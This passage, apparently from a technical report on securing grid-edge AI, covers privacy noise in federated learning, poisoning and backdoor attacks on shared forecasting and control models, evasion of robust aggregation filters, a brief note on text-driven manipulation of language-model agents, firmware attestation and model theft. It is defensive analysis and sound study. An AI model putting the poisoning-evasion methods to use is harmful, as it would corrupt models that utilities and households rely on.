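With C = 1, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, σ is 9.7, so each weight receives noise with a standard deviation nearly ten times the maximum update length. If sites A to E all add this much, the noise in their average is 4.3, which would make the model useless. With 1,000 sites, the noise in the average would be 0.3.

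Secure aggregation reduces the noise needed because the server receives only the total. Each site adds a small share of noise, and the shares together equal what one site would need alone. The noise in the average then falls to 1.9 for five sites and 0.01 for 1,000. A large group of households could get strong protection and still train a useful model, but five solar sites could not do both.

The risk also accumulates because each round reveals a little more (*Federated Learning Architecture*, 2026). *IntraShuffler* (Riya, Kotevska and Sun, 2026) simulated 200 participants over 50 rounds, with 20 taking part in each, so the average participant joined five. If each of those five rounds had a privacy loss (ε) of 1, simple addition would give a cautious estimate of 5 in total.

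The study also found that a server that knew the noise level could remove part of the noise. In a test using household electricity data, this let the server distinguish homes that were active by day from those active at night. Across the study's datasets, the attack succeeded 41% of the time when ε was at most 1, 63% when it was between 1 and 4, and 81% when it was higher, meaning the noise was weaker. The study's proposed defence adds a computer that mixes individual weights from different participants before the server receives them. This cut the success rate to between 32% and 36%, but someone has to run that computer and everyone has to trust it.

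Noise also gave only partial protection in tests by Meijer and colleagues. It raised the error of their own attack from almost zero to 0.59, but another attack, trained on noisy gradients, had an error of 0.22.

### The loss in forecast accuracy

Masks barely reduce accuracy, but noise can reduce it a lot. Riya and colleagues compared only noisy versions of their forecasts, so their results don't show how much accuracy the noise removed. *Federated Learning for Financial Forecasting* (2025) provides a clearer comparison, using a model trained to predict share prices with clipped updates and added noise. The model's error score was 12% higher than with central training and 8% higher than when participants trained alone, and its predictions were close to random. The paper did not calculate ε, so it is unclear how much privacy the participants gained.

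The loss of accuracy can also be uneven. In the health-data study that cites the US guidance, stronger noise reduced accuracy more for people without high blood pressure than for those with it. On a grid, a site with unusual patterns, such as the shaded site E, could lose more accuracy than the others.

The forecast accuracy figures also need some caution, because Rashid and colleagues separated each load curve into fast and slow components before setting aside the test data. The test inputs therefore contained traces of later readings, and forecasts in real use would probably be less accurate. This does not affect the comparison of accuracy with and without masks.

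### What "data stays local" promises

Keeping data local means there is no central archive of raw readings to steal, which is valuable where data-protection law or a commercial contract restricts sharing. The server, the other participants and the users of the finished model may still be able to learn something about those readings. An owner should therefore treat model updates as sensitive data, encrypting them in transit and requiring the server to delete them after use.

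The amount of extra protection worth adding depends on the data. Solar output mostly follows the weather, which is public, so sites A to E could reasonably rely on several local training steps, secure aggregation and a check of each model they receive. Household consumption data also needs added noise, and enough participants to keep the model useful despite it. A household that cannot join a large group may be better off with a model that trains only on its own meter data and never sends an update.

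## Can one compromised participant corrupt the shared model?

One compromised participant can corrupt the shared model if updates are combined by plain averaging. Suppose sites A to E are all in full sun and train the one-weight solar forecast together, each with equal influence. Sites A to D upload weight changes of 0.10, 0.12, 0.11 and 0.09, but an attacker at site E uploads −5.0. The average is about −0.92, so the weight falls from 0.70 to −0.22 and the model predicts that solar panels will consume power.

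A careful attacker would aim for a less obvious result. Uploading −1.42 makes the average −0.20 and the weight 0.50, a weight that looks plausible but underestimates output at every site. Each site reports its own number of readings, so if the server gives more influence to sites with more readings, the attacker can also gain influence by claiming a huge number.

An attacker can also train on false data, which nobody else can inspect because it never leaves the site.

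### Filtering out extreme updates

Robust aggregation rules replace the average with a calculation that a few extreme values cannot move far.

| Rule | What the server does | Change to the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Averages all five updates | −0.92 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest, then averages the rest | 0.10 |
| Median | Takes the middle value | 0.10 |
| Krum | Picks the update with the closest neighbours | 0.10 or 0.11 |

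Krum scores each update by summing its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of participants and f is the number of attackers the owner wants to tolerate. With n = 5 and f = 1, each score covers two neighbours. The updates 0.10 and 0.11 tie for the lowest score, 0.0002, while −5.0 scores about 52.

Trimmed mean and median treat each of the model's weights separately, while Krum compares whole updates. All three methods need enough honest participants. With only two participants, the median is the same as the average, and if their updates differ, the server cannot determine which one is wrong.

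### Poison that resembles an honest update

An attacker can avoid the filter by staying within the range of honest updates. If site E uploads 0.09, the trimmed mean is 0.10, compared with an average of 0.105 for the four honest sites. This reduces one round's progress by only 5%, because the honest updates are close together. When sites have more varied data, the attacker can shift the mean further without being filtered out. Small shifts across thousands of weights can also add up to a large change in the model's behaviour.

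In *Targeted Adversarial Poisoning Attack Against Robust Aggregation in Federated Learning*, Zhang and Sikdar (2025) tested this on a model that classifies voltage signals as normal or as one of four kinds of disturbance. Ten sites with uneven data trained the model, and six, eight or ten of them took part in each round. The attack was designed to make the model classify a third harmonic, a repeating distortion of the voltage wave, as a brief transient. An operator who trusted the result might ignore a lasting fault. The compromised sites trained on relabelled data but kept the overall size of their models close to that of an honest site's model.

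The first defence discarded the models with the largest and smallest overall size and averaged the rest. An attacker who controlled one site had no success. When the attacker controlled two sites and six sites took part in each round, the shared model mislabelled 77% of third harmonics on average over 100 rounds. It still classified more than 99% of the other signals correctly, so a test of those classes alone would not reveal the attack. Which sites the attacker controls probably also matters, because the team's rounding rule put one compromised site in each six-site round whether the attacker controlled one or two.

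Trimmed mean did better against this attack, which had a success rate of 20% with two compromised sites and 56% with three. The attack failed completely when all ten sites took part in every round. But another attack, designed to get past trimming, reached 88% with three compromised sites and six participants per round.

### Poisoned forecasts and backdoors

*Towards secure federated learning for energy forecasting under adversarial attacks* (Sievers, Kumbhani and colleagues, 2026) measured how much one participant's false data affects others. The study used half-hourly readings from 20 Australian homes with solar panels. The homes trained forecasting models in pairs, with one home in each pair compromised. The attacker added either random noise or changes generated by a neural network trained to mislead a forecasting model to the compromised home's training data.

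At the highest attack strength, the learned changes raised the honest homes' forecast error by 131% for solar output and 46% for electricity demand. The team suggests that solar forecasts are easier to attack because solar output follows similar patterns in different homes, so a misleading pattern can carry over from one home to another.

A backdoor is meant to do damage only when a certain condition, called a trigger, is met. In this study, the trigger was the period from 10:30 to 12:30 each day. Solar forecast errors rose by up to 48% in those two hours, but also by 25% at other times, which would make the attack easier to notice. For net demand (consumption minus solar output), the figures were 26% and 4%.

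The table compares defences for solar forecasts by the change in the honest homes' error relative to a shared model that was not attacked. The backdoor figures cover only the targeted hours and come from separate runs.

| Defence | Random noise | Learned changes | Backdoor with learned changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +41% | +131% | +45% |
| Groups of five instead of two | +19% | +35% | +14% |
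| Less influence for models with larger errors | +17% | +2% | +10% |
| Retraining at each home | −1% | −2% | 0% |
| All three | +2% | +1% | +1% |

The 131% figure applies to a group in which half the members are compromised. With one attacker among five, the increase was 35%, which is a better guide for sites A to E. The team did not test trimmed mean or Krum, and neither would help in a group of two.

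Retraining looks like the best single defence, but it may work because each home largely replaces the shared model with its own. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on one home alone, so it is unclear whether a home that retrains still gains anything from the others. Reducing the influence of inaccurate models was less reliable. For net demand, it made the random-noise backdoor slightly more damaging: the backdoor raised the error by 28% with this defence and by 22% without it.

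### False results from a trained model

In vertical federated learning, where each participant runs its own part of the model, an attacker can also do harm after training. Tucker, Hossain and Singh (2024) tested this at NREL in *Performance Evaluation of Vertical Federated Machine Learning Against Adversarial Threats*, using a simulated 13-bus feeder and three batteries that adjusted their power according to voltage. Local models for three areas each sent six numbers to a control centre, which combined them to decide whether someone was tampering with the voltage control.

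The table shows how often the control centre was right when it averaged the three sets of numbers.

| Condition of one local model | Is there an attack? | Where is the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99% | 96% |
| Silent | 95% | 87% |
| Repeating old results | 79% | 69% |
| Sending false high values | 50% | 36% |

The 50% is no better than chance. The other published scores show that the detector reported an attack on every sample. Using the highest value instead of the average also gave 50%.

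A missing participant did much less harm than one that sent false information, so a control centre that suspects a local model has been compromised should leave it out. The team plans to develop a way of combining local models that is more resistant to corruption.

### Four microgrids that learn to defend themselves

*Byzantine-Resilient Federated Multi-Agent Optimization Framework for Cyber-Secure Interconnected Microgrids* (Peivand and Nosratabadi, 2026) combines several of these ideas in one controller. The simulations covered four connected microgrids, first with 30 buses each and then with 118. Each controller learns by trial and error to resist false measurements. It can change the reactance of some lines (a moving target defence), redirect battery power, adjust power exchange with neighbouring microgrids, or disconnect its microgrid from the others (islanding).

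Each controller has a shared encoder, which turns measurements into a compact summary, and private heads, which use that summary to choose actions and estimate their value. Only the encoder takes part in federated learning. The heads stay at the microgrid, which keeps the number and location of its adjustable lines and batteries hidden from the server.

After training locally, each microgrid clips its encoder update and adds privacy noise. It then uploads the update with two numbers, its average reward R and a score q for how well it detects attacks. The score falls when the microgrid raises false alarms. The server combines the four updates in two steps:

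1. For each weight in the encoder, it drops the highest and lowest of the four values and averages the other two. The result is the trimmed mean, TM.
2. It gives each microgrid an influence wᵢ = Rᵢqᵢ / Σⱼ Rⱼqⱼ and changes the encoder by Σᵢ wᵢ TM.

The second step has no effect as published. TM combines all four updates, so it is the same for every microgrid, and the influences add up to 1:

Σᵢ wᵢ TM = TM × Σᵢ wᵢ = TM

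The result is an ordinary trimmed mean whatever the rewards are. But the paper reports different results for the two rules, so the software may apply the influences to individual updates instead, or the differences may come from chance variation between runs.

If the influences do work in the software, they create another weakness, because each microgrid reports its own reward R and score q. If three honest microgrids each report a reward of 1,000 and a score of 0.64, close to the published averages, an attacker who reports 10,000 and 1.0 gets 84% of the influence. The server cannot easily check these numbers, because it cannot run the complete controller without the private heads.

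The paper also states that training converges if fewer than a quarter of the participating microgrids are malicious. With four microgrids, this guarantee does not cover even one attacker; that would take at least five. Trimming can still remove one extreme value out of four, but the stated theory does not guarantee that training will converge in that case.

### What the microgrid results support

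In a direct poisoning test, the new rule reduced the error in the combined update by 98.62% compared with plain averaging. However, the false updates were 22 to 131 times as large as an honest one, and trimming easily removes values that large. The test does not cover an attacker who keeps false updates within the range of honest ones.

The broader comparison on the 118-bus microgrids shows no clear advantage for the new rule.

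| Rule | Average reward | Attacked steps detected | Detection quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1,083 | 56.5% | 0.638 |
| Median | 929 | 59.0% | 0.610 |
| Trimmed mean | 1,100 | 57.1% | 0.623 |
| Krum | 1,114 | 57.1% | 0.635 |
| Reward-weighted | 980 | 58.4% | 0.637 |

It does not score best in any column here or in the 30-bus results. It did reduce false alarms at some microgrids, including one that had 520, compared with 914 under the median.

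On the 118-bus system, federated learning itself raised detection only slightly, from 54.6% to 55.3% of attacked steps, but false alarms rose much more, from 8.8% to 14.2% of normal steps. It helped more when a controller moved to a microgrid it had not trained on. Detection fell by 1.6 percentage points with federated learning, compared with 5.4 for controllers that had trained alone.

Islanding happened 4,649 times with federated learning and 2,811 times without it. Peivand and Nosratabadi describe the response as intelligent because 77.8% of the federated events coincided with an attack. But attacks were very common in the simulation. The detector's published precision (93.7%), detection rate (55.3%) and false-alarm rate (14.2%) allow an estimate of the share of time p under attack:

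0.937 = 0.553p / (0.553p + 0.142(1 − p))

This gives p ≈ 0.79. Islanding at random would therefore have coincided with an attack about as often. The other 22% of events, roughly 1,000 disconnections, happened without an attack. A neighbour also disconnected in only 20% of cases, so islanding did not spread widely.

### Attacks on controllers that learn by trial and error

Controllers like these may be harder to protect than forecasting models, because their actions affect the data they learn from next. *When to Intervene?* (Zheng and Chen, October 2026) presents an attack that interferes only when a controller has low confidence in its next action. In one test, the attack interfered at about 6% of the controller's steps and did more damage on average than interference at random moments.

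The attack was tested on three simple control tasks, with 10 of 30 participants compromised. In a simulated moon landing, where 200 points counts as success, it cut the average score by 193 points under trimmed mean and by 434 under the median. Results varied widely between tasks, and trimmed mean almost completely protected a pole-balancing task. Under plain averaging, the attacked landing controllers scored 57 points higher than those not attacked. The tests show that the standard filters can fail, but with three runs per setting and no grid simulation, they cannot be used to predict the damage to a voltage controller.

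One countermeasure tracked suspicious updates over many rounds. It flagged about 98% of malicious updates but also rejected 23% to 32% of honest ones, and some damage remained. Zheng and Chen therefore recommend monitoring the controller's behaviour as well as its updates. A gateway could do this locally by recording how a new model changes the controller's decisions in familiar situations.

### Honest sites that look like attackers

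Filters can also exclude the sites that most need a better model. In the original example, where site E is shaded, local training gives updates of 0.10, 0.08, 0.14, 0.20 and −0.20 for sites A to E. Trimmed mean drops the updates from D and E and sets the weight to 0.807. The model then predicts 80.7 kW for site E in full sun, but the site produces only 50 kW. An equally weighted average of all five updates would have led to a prediction of 76.4 kW.

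An attacker in full sun could also upload −0.20, and no filter that compares only the updates could tell the two apart. The same problem affects the first site to experience a rare storm or fault, because its update will look the most suspicious even though its data may be the most valuable in the group.

The owner can compare each site with its own history instead. Site E has always sent unusual updates, so another one isn't alarming, but a sudden change at site A might be. A patient attacker can defeat this check by sending unusual updates from the start. Visiting site E would settle whether the shade is real. Until then, site E could keep a private final layer or retrain the shared model on its own data. Either would improve its forecasts without giving it more influence over the other sites.

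### Filtering updates that the server cannot read

As *CQSA* (2026) notes, secure aggregation limits the server's ability to detect Byzantine participants. In the first example, the server would receive only the total, −4.58, which would not show that site E caused it.

One solution is to filter the updates while they remain encrypted. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) explain in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* why this takes a lot of computation. Most filters sort or compare values, and a computer working on encrypted values has to carry out every comparison in full, because stopping early would reveal something about them. *PRoVeFL* (2026) combines filtering with homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers. Its tests ran on a machine with 112 logical processors and 256 GB of memory. A utility could afford such a server, but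 a substation gateway has far less capacity.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (Rahmati and Rahmati, 2026) reports much lower computational overhead, at 18%, and resistance to attack when 40% of participants are malicious. The tests used general network-intrusion data, so the results may not carry over to grid models.

Limiting the length of each update takes less computation than a full filter. Each site sends a cryptographic proof that its hidden update is no longer than the limit. If the limit were 0.20, the attacker at site E could send nothing lower than −0.20, instead of −5.0, and the average would be 0.044. The model would still improve, but at less than half the normal speed.

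Large schemes could also hide individual updates within groups and filter the group totals. With 1,000 households in 50 groups of 20, one attacker spoils one total, and the server discards that total along with the updates of 19 honest households. But 26 attackers, less than 3% of the households, would spoil most of the totals if each were in a different group.

Lesaignoux and colleagues propose a protocol for a different threat, a server that cheats when it filters updates. The server publishes proofs that it applied the agreed rule to every update. Accuracy fell by less than 4% on average under attack, and creating and checking the proofs took minutes. At five minutes a round, 50 rounds would take about four hours, which is acceptable for overnight training. However, the server still reads every update, so the protocol does not protect the sites' data from the server.

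Sites A to E are too few to divide into groups. Since their solar output reveals little, they could reasonably let the server read and filter their updates instead of masking them. Households have more to lose from exposure, so masked updates with a length limit suit them better.

### Poison disguised as privacy noise

Differential privacy makes honest updates look random, so malicious ones are harder to detect. The strong protection described earlier added noise with a standard deviation of 9.7 to each weight, so an upload of −5.0 would look ordinary.

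In *Exploiting Gaussian Noise Variance for Dynamic Differential Poisoning in Federated Learning*, Hossain, Badsha and colleagues (2025) used four years of household electricity readings to simulate an attack on a shared model. The attacker sends harmful noise that resembles the noise added to protect privacy, and adjusts its strength according to the model's errors. This attack outperformed a simpler one by 6.8% to 13.8% against three detectors.

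They propose adjusting the amount of privacy noise with a learning program that weighs the model's accuracy against the harm an attacker could do. Less noise makes poison harder to hide but reveals more about each household. The program relies on results from earlier simulations of the same attack, so it may set the noise poorly for a new one.

The server could instead filter the updates and then add noise to the combined model. This needs much less noise, but participants must trust the server with their original updates.

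If the noise is too weak to hide poisoned updates, it may also fail to protect the data. Peivand and Nosratabadi added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. By the formula in the previous section, with δ = 0.00001, this gives an ε of 1 only if the microgrids clip each update to a length of about 0.002. The listed settings do not include the clipping length, so the strength of the protection is unclear.

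### Testing a model before using it

Since filters can miss poisoned updates, each site should treat a new shared model as untrusted. Zhang and Sikdar suggest that the server test updates on its own validation data, run suspicious ones in isolation, and delay including them until several independent participants show the same trend. A utility may have suitable validation data from its own equipment. If not, the server could generate artificial data from the shared model, but an already poisoned model would make the tests misleading.

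The gateways can run further tests without sharing any telemetry. Site C could keep using its current model while the new one makes forecasts in the background for a few weeks, then compare the two models' errors. Each site should decide for itself whether to adopt the new model, because a compromised site could falsely report that the model passed.

A backdoor may not show up in the average error. In the net-demand test by Sievers and colleagues, the error rose by 26% in the targeted hours but only about 6% over the whole day. Testers should therefore check errors separately by hour, season, weather and voltage. They can still miss a trigger they did not think of, such as a public holiday or a rare combination of readings, so the fixed limits on a controller's output have to stay in place even after a model passes every test.

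Background tests also reveal less about a controller than about a forecast. The gateway can record the setpoints a new controller would have chosen, but not how the feeder would have responded to them. The new controller therefore needs to be tested in a simulator first, including with false measurements and failed communications. One site could then use it under tight limits before the other four adopt it, because a mistake at one site moves the feeder's voltage much less than the same mistake at all five.

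Each gateway should keep an earlier approved model and be able to return to it without contacting the server. The most recent version may not be safe, because an attacker could have started poisoning the model months before anyone noticed. The owners would then have to restore a version from before the attack and repeat the later training without the compromised site.

Repeating that training is easier if the server has kept every site's updates, but deleting them after use protects the sites' data. With secure aggregation, the server never has the individual updates. A practical compromise is to save regular copies of the shared model and delete the updates, though the honest sites will then have to retrain from the last clean copy.

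## How are control software and trained models protected against tampering and theft?

The gateway at site C can refuse bad setpoints, compare its meter readings and test new models, but these checks are all software, so an attacker who replaces the software removes them. The device therefore needs to start from code that nobody can rewrite remotely.

### A chain of trust from hardware to model

At the factory, the manufacturer stores a small program and a public key in memory that nobody can change afterwards. Together these form a hardware root of trust. In secure boot, each stage checks the next one before running it:

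1. When the power comes on, the fixed program uses the fixed key to check the signature on the bootloader, which starts the rest of the software.
2. The bootloader checks the firmware.
3. The firmware checks the control program.
4. The control program checks the model file before loading it.

The supplier signs a file by calculating its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes, and encoding the signature with a private key. The device recalculates the hash and uses the public key to confirm the signature. If this check fails, the device either stops or loads a recovery copy.

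If the chain of signature checks ends at the control program, the model is left unprotected, because a neural network's weights are data, not code. Changing the weights can alter the controller's decisions as much as rewriting the program would. The signature should therefore cover the weights and the settings that scale the model's inputs, since a wrong scale has the same effect as a false meter reading. A signature shows only who approved the file, so a poisoned model can still carry a valid one.

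An attacker could also reinstall an old file with a known flaw, because its signature would still be genuine. This could bring back the flaw that Hitachi fixed in its signature check, for example. Rollback protection prevents this with a hardware counter that can only go up. The device refuses any file whose version number is lower than the counter's value.

This conflicts with the advice to keep an earlier model in case the new one turns out to be poisoned. One solution is for the supplier to sign the old model again under a new version number, but a disconnected site could not download the re-signed copy. Another is to raise the counter only after the new version has run well for a few weeks, which leaves the old version installable until then. Separate counters would let the owner choose the slower method for models and the stricter one for firmware.

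### Proving which software is running

Secure boot happens inside the device, so the DERMS cannot tell whether it worked. Attestation gives remote computers evidence. At site C it would work like this:

1. A verifier, which is a computer the owner trusts, sends the gateway a new random number.
2. The gateway's security chip already holds a measurement *m* of the software. During start-up, each stage hashed the next file before running it, and the chip updated its record to m(new) = H(m(old) ‖ H(file)), where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end.
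3. The chip signs *m* and the random number with a private key that never leaves it.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the random number, then compares *m* with a list of approved values.
5. If they match, the verifier releases something the gateway needs, such as the key that decrypts its model.

As in DNP3 authentication, the random number stops an attacker from reusing an old reply. Software can add to *m* but cannot set it to a chosen value, so an altered program cannot erase the record of its own loading. The reply contains no telemetry, so the method suits sites that keep their data local.

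Software can change after a device reports on it, so Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* recommends treating each release as a lease that the device must renew with fresh evidence. With a 24-hour lease, a gateway altered just after a check could keep its access for almost a day. A shorter lease reduces that time but makes the site more dependent on its connection.

Someone also has to maintain the list of approved values. Three bootloaders, four firmware versions and five models give 60 combinations. Local training makes the list harder to maintain, because if site E retrains the shared model on data from its own shaded panels, the result matches no approved value and changes with every retraining. The verifier could instead measure the shared model and the training program, and rely on fixed output limits to restrict the effect of whatever the local layer learns.

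### What attestation cannot show

A matching report means that the device loaded approved files. If the approved firmware has a flaw, the report stays the same after an attacker discovers the flaw. An attacker who exploits the flaw to change the program in memory may also leave *m* unchanged, because the chip recorded *m* at start-up. The report also doesn't show whether someone has rewired a meter.

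Microsoft distinguishes attestation from provenance, which is evidence of where a file came from and how its producer built it. The verifier should require both kinds of evidence, because a device in an approved state can load a poisoned model and a genuine model can run on a compromised device.

Language-model agents add another gap, because text they read while running can change their behaviour without changing any file. The guidance recommends that a fixed program outside the model approve each action, with an independent approval or interlock for actions that are hard to reverse. This guidance comes from a vendor and includes no test results.

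### Detecting altered inverter firmware

Many inverters have no security chip. In *Hardware-Assisted Detection of Firmware Attacks in Inverter-Based Cyberphysical Microgrids*, Kuruvila, Zografopoulos and colleagues (2020) looked for signs of tampering in the pattern of instructions the processor runs. They used commercial firmware for a Texas Instruments solar microinverter, a small inverter that serves a single panel.

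One proposed method for detecting altered inverter firmware uses 30 counters. Five count arithmetic, logic, load, store and branch instructions separately. The other 25 count pairs of these types, such as a load followed immediately by arithmetic. After every 50 instructions, a trained classifier uses the counts to label the block clean or altered. The researchers made four altered versions of the firmware. Two interrupted the inverter or its power-optimising function, and two corrupted the measurements which that function uses.

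| Test | Accuracy | Published precision | Published recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 counters, one clean and four altered versions | 76.4% | 95.1% | 79.5% |
| Three counters, same versions | 80.3% | 100% | – |
| All 30 counters, equal amounts of clean and altered code | 93.75% | 91.7% | 95.7% |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of altered blocks that the classifier finds. The first row is much worse than it looks. If a classifier never recognises a clean block, its accuracy is

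1 / (1/precision + 1/recall − 1) = 1 / (1/0.951 + 1/0.795 − 1) = 0.764

This is exactly the published accuracy. Labelling even one clean block correctly would have raised it, so the classifier must have labelled every clean block as altered. The 80.3% in the second row is about what a detector would score if it always raised an alarm, because four of the five versions were altered.

The balanced test is more encouraging, but its three scores are consistent with three mistakes in a test of just 48 blocks. The team also trained and tested the classifier on blocks from the same five versions, so the result is little evidence of how it would handle an attack it has never encountered.

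The processor could count only clock cycles, so the team took the counts from the firmware file after converting it back into readable instructions. Comparing the file's hash with the approved one would have caught all four changes without any machine learning. Counters would improve on that check only if manufacturers built them into the processor, where they could also catch changes made after start-up. This appears practical, since adding them to a simple processor design required at most 1.2% more logic.

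### Protecting the detector itself

An attacker who controls a gateway can also silence its intrusion detector. Zografopoulos and colleagues propose running the sensitive parts of the detector in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the device. Intel SGX and Arm TrustZone provide such environments. Even malware that controls the operating system would usually be unable to read the detector's model or change its scores.

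One design puts detectors in the equipment that forwards messages between sites. Each detector scores how suspicious a communication link looks, and the network routes messages around links with bad scores. If the forwarding equipment is too slow to run a detector, the detector could go in a gateway or substation instead.

The task force presents this as a proposal, without test results, and lists several weaknesses. An attacker could flood the protected area with requests, infer its secrets from timing or power use, or exploit a bug in its code. The operating system may also still deliver the readings, in which case the isolation doesn't help if the system changes 1.06 pu to 1.01 before the detector receives the value. If meters signed their own readings, the detector could recognize the altered value.

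The same technology could ease the conflict between masking updates and filtering them in federated learning. Each site would require an attestation report from the aggregator server, then send its unmasked updates to an isolated program there. The program would filter out poisoned updates without showing any of them to the server's operator. Sites would have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the operator, and the timing and power weaknesses would remain.

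### Old devices and physical access

Secure boot is difficult to add later. Kuruvila and colleagues note that it takes extra hardware and extensive redesign, while many DER controllers have little computing power and run a single program with no operating system.

An owner can put a newer gateway in front of an old inverter and let only the gateway install firmware, after checking the signature. Anyone who can plug a cable into the inverter can still bypass the gateway. Checking the inverter's version number can't rule out tampering, because altered firmware can report the correct number. Where the hardware allows it, the gateway could read back the whole firmware and calculate its hash, but altered firmware might return a clean copy. A technician can check the firmware more reliably by connecting directly to the memory chip, but this requires a site visit.

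Operators can also identify old equipment by its physical characteristics. Zografopoulos and colleagues describe a method that uses little computing power to derive a hard-to-clone identity for a device from its battery. The method helps show that a message came from the right battery system, but not which software that system is running.

Physical access matters more at the grid edge than in a control room because many edge sites are unstaffed. Locks and tamper switches make each site harder to attack. Giving each device its own keys stops an attack from spreading, because an intruder who opens the gateway at one site gains nothing that works at another.

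### The supplier's update server

An attacker who compromises an update server can tamper with devices without visiting their sites. Kuruvila and colleagues cite a 2015 report of a remote retrofit that reached 800,000 microinverters on the Hawaiian island of Oahu in one day. Updates this fast help operators repair flaws, but they could also let an attacker introduce flaws just as quickly.

If the signing key is kept off the update server, an intruder on that server can withhold updates or offer old ones, which rollback protection blocks, but cannot create new firmware that devices will accept. The key should be kept in separate hardware, and signing should require two people. These measures don't protect the computers that build the firmware, where inserted malicious code would receive a genuine signature. To detect such code, a second team could independently build the firmware from the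 same source code and compare the hashes before anyone signs it.

Suppliers can also publish a software bill of materials, a list of the components in their product, so owners can check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. Zografopoulos and colleagues consider this practice immature and cite a field study that found such lists fall short of their promised benefits.

Releasing updates in stages gives the supplier time to notice a problem. If a supplier has 100,000 inverters of 5 kW each, or 500 MW in total, a faulty update that shuts them all down at once removes more power than the 300 MW loss in the earlier frequency example. Updating 2,000 inverters at a time limits the loss from a faulty first batch to 10 MW, but at one batch a day, an urgent security fix takes 50 days to reach every inverter. Starting with 100 inverters and increasing each batch tenfold is a reasonable compromise.

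Releasing an update in stages doesn't help if its malicious code waits for a set date, because every device may have the update by then. The fixed output limits should therefore be in a separate component with a different signing key, so that no single update can remove them.

### Recovering from a bad update

A device can keep two copies of its firmware. It installs an update over the inactive copy, restarts from that copy, and makes the update permanent only after the new version passes a set of tests. If the new version crashes or fails to report success within a few minutes, a timer restarts the device from the old copy.

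This could have helped against the corrupted firmware that made the Polish RTUs restart endlessly, if the attackers could not overwrite both copies. A third, minimal copy in memory that remote users cannot write to would help even if both were overwritten. It needs only to hold the site at a safe output and accept signed firmware.

A test that only checks whether the device works after an update will catch a crash but miss an update that makes the device start reducing output at 1.09 pu instead of 1.05 pu. The tests should include a few set voltages for which the correct response is known. As with a new model, one site should try the new version before the other four install it.

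### What a thief gains

Tampering changes how a device behaves, so it leaves something to detect, but theft may leave everything working. The value of what a thief takes and the owner's ability to respond vary a lot.

| Stolen item | What it gives a thief | What the owner can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Control code | A competing product, and time to search for flaws | Sue, and fix flaws before the thief finds them |
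| Settings and network diagrams | Safety limits, sensor positions, and which sites share a feeder | Change some settings, though the feeder stays the same |
| Trained weights | A copy of the model, a way to plan misleading readings, and possibly traces of training data | Train a different model |
| A device's key | The ability to impersonate one site | Revoke the key |
| A supplier's signing key | Firmware that every device of the brand accepts | Replace the trusted key on every device, if the hardware permits it |

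Stolen settings and weights also make other attacks more effective. A diagram of sensor positions would help an attacker avoid Blakely's context check, and a controller's weights would make attacks like Chung and Zhang's possible.

### The theft of American Superconductor's wind-turbine code

The best-documented theft of grid control software involved an employee and a customer of American Superconductor (AMSC), a US company whose software regulated the flow of electricity from wind turbines to the grid. The customer, the Chinese turbine manufacturer Sinovel, had agreed to buy more than $800 million of AMSC's products and services.

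According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Company Sinovel Wind Group Convicted of Theft of Trade Secrets*, Sinovel persuaded Dejan Karabasevic, head of automation engineering at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary, to work for it instead. On 7 March 2011, he secretly downloaded the source code from an AMSC computer in Wisconsin to one in Klagenfurt. Sinovel then installed software compiled from that code in several turbines in Massachusetts. AMSC lost more than $1 billion in shareholder value and almost 700 jobs, over half its workforce.

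A jury convicted Sinovel in January 2018, almost seven years after the download. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group*, the court put AMSC's losses at more than $550 million and imposed the maximum fine of $1.5 million. Sinovel also agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million in restitution, about a tenth of the loss. The American builders of the Massachusetts turbines helped the prosecution.

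No protection on the turbines would have prevented this theft, because a senior engineer took the code from a company computer. Limiting which engineers could download the complete source code, and raising an alarm when someone did, would have been more relevant. The case concerns commercial theft, and the court records describe no attack on the grid, but someone with the source code could also have searched it for flaws.

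### Copying a model from a device

A thief can get a model by buying or stealing a gateway that contains it. If the model file is unencrypted, the thief can copy it from the memory chip. Encryption protects the model while the gateway is switched off, as long as the key is not stored on the same chip or shared with other gateways.

The device has to decrypt the model to run it, and Microsoft treats theft from a running device as a separate problem from theft from storage. A compromised operating system can copy the weights from ordinary memory. A trusted execution environment blocks this route, but if the device has a separate AI chip, the protection also has to cover that chip and the path to it. Otherwise, the weights may be exposed as soon as they leave the main processor.

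Releasing the key only after attestation means that a stolen gateway cannot get the key once the owner has reported the theft. However, site C may restart after a blackout while the communication network is still down, and its AI controller cannot start without the key. The gateway should then apply the fixed 75 kW limit, which needs no secret model.

The security chip can instead store the key and release it locally if the measurement *m* is correct. This lets site C restart alone, but a stolen gateway could also restart this way. For a small voltage controller, availability probably matters more than secrecy. A supplier might put secrecy first for a model that cost millions to train.

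### Copying a model through its answers

Someone can work out a device's control rule from its behaviour without ever opening it. If an inverter responds linearly to voltage and absorbs 20 kvar of reactive power at 1.06 pu and 30 kvar at 1.07 pu, those two readings are enough to work out the whole rule, which is 10 kvar for every 0.01 pu above 1.04. A linear model with *n* inputs has *n* weights and a constant, so *n* + 1 suitable queries are enough to solve for them.

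Copying a neural network usually takes far more queries. The thief collects pairs of inputs and outputs, then trains a second network to imitate the first. Shahbaz and colleagues used this method legitimately to train their small networks, and their mixed results suggest that a stolen copy might be good enough to study but not to rely on.

Query limits slow down the copying of a model behind an online forecasting service. At 100 questions a day, collecting 8,640 answers takes 87 days. The limits do little to protect a controller, because one that acts every ten seconds produces that many answers in a day of normal operation, and anyone who can measure the voltage and power at its terminals can record them. The recordings would mostly cover ordinary conditions, so the copy would be least accurate in emergencies. Rounding published forecasts to the nearest kilowatt also reduces what each answer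 reveals, but a controller's physical output is harder to disguise.

A watermark helps to prove that a model was stolen. The owner trains the model to give unusual answers to a few secret inputs, then tries those inputs on a suspected copy. If an unrelated model had a one in ten chance of matching each answer, its chance of matching ten independent answers would be one in ten billion.

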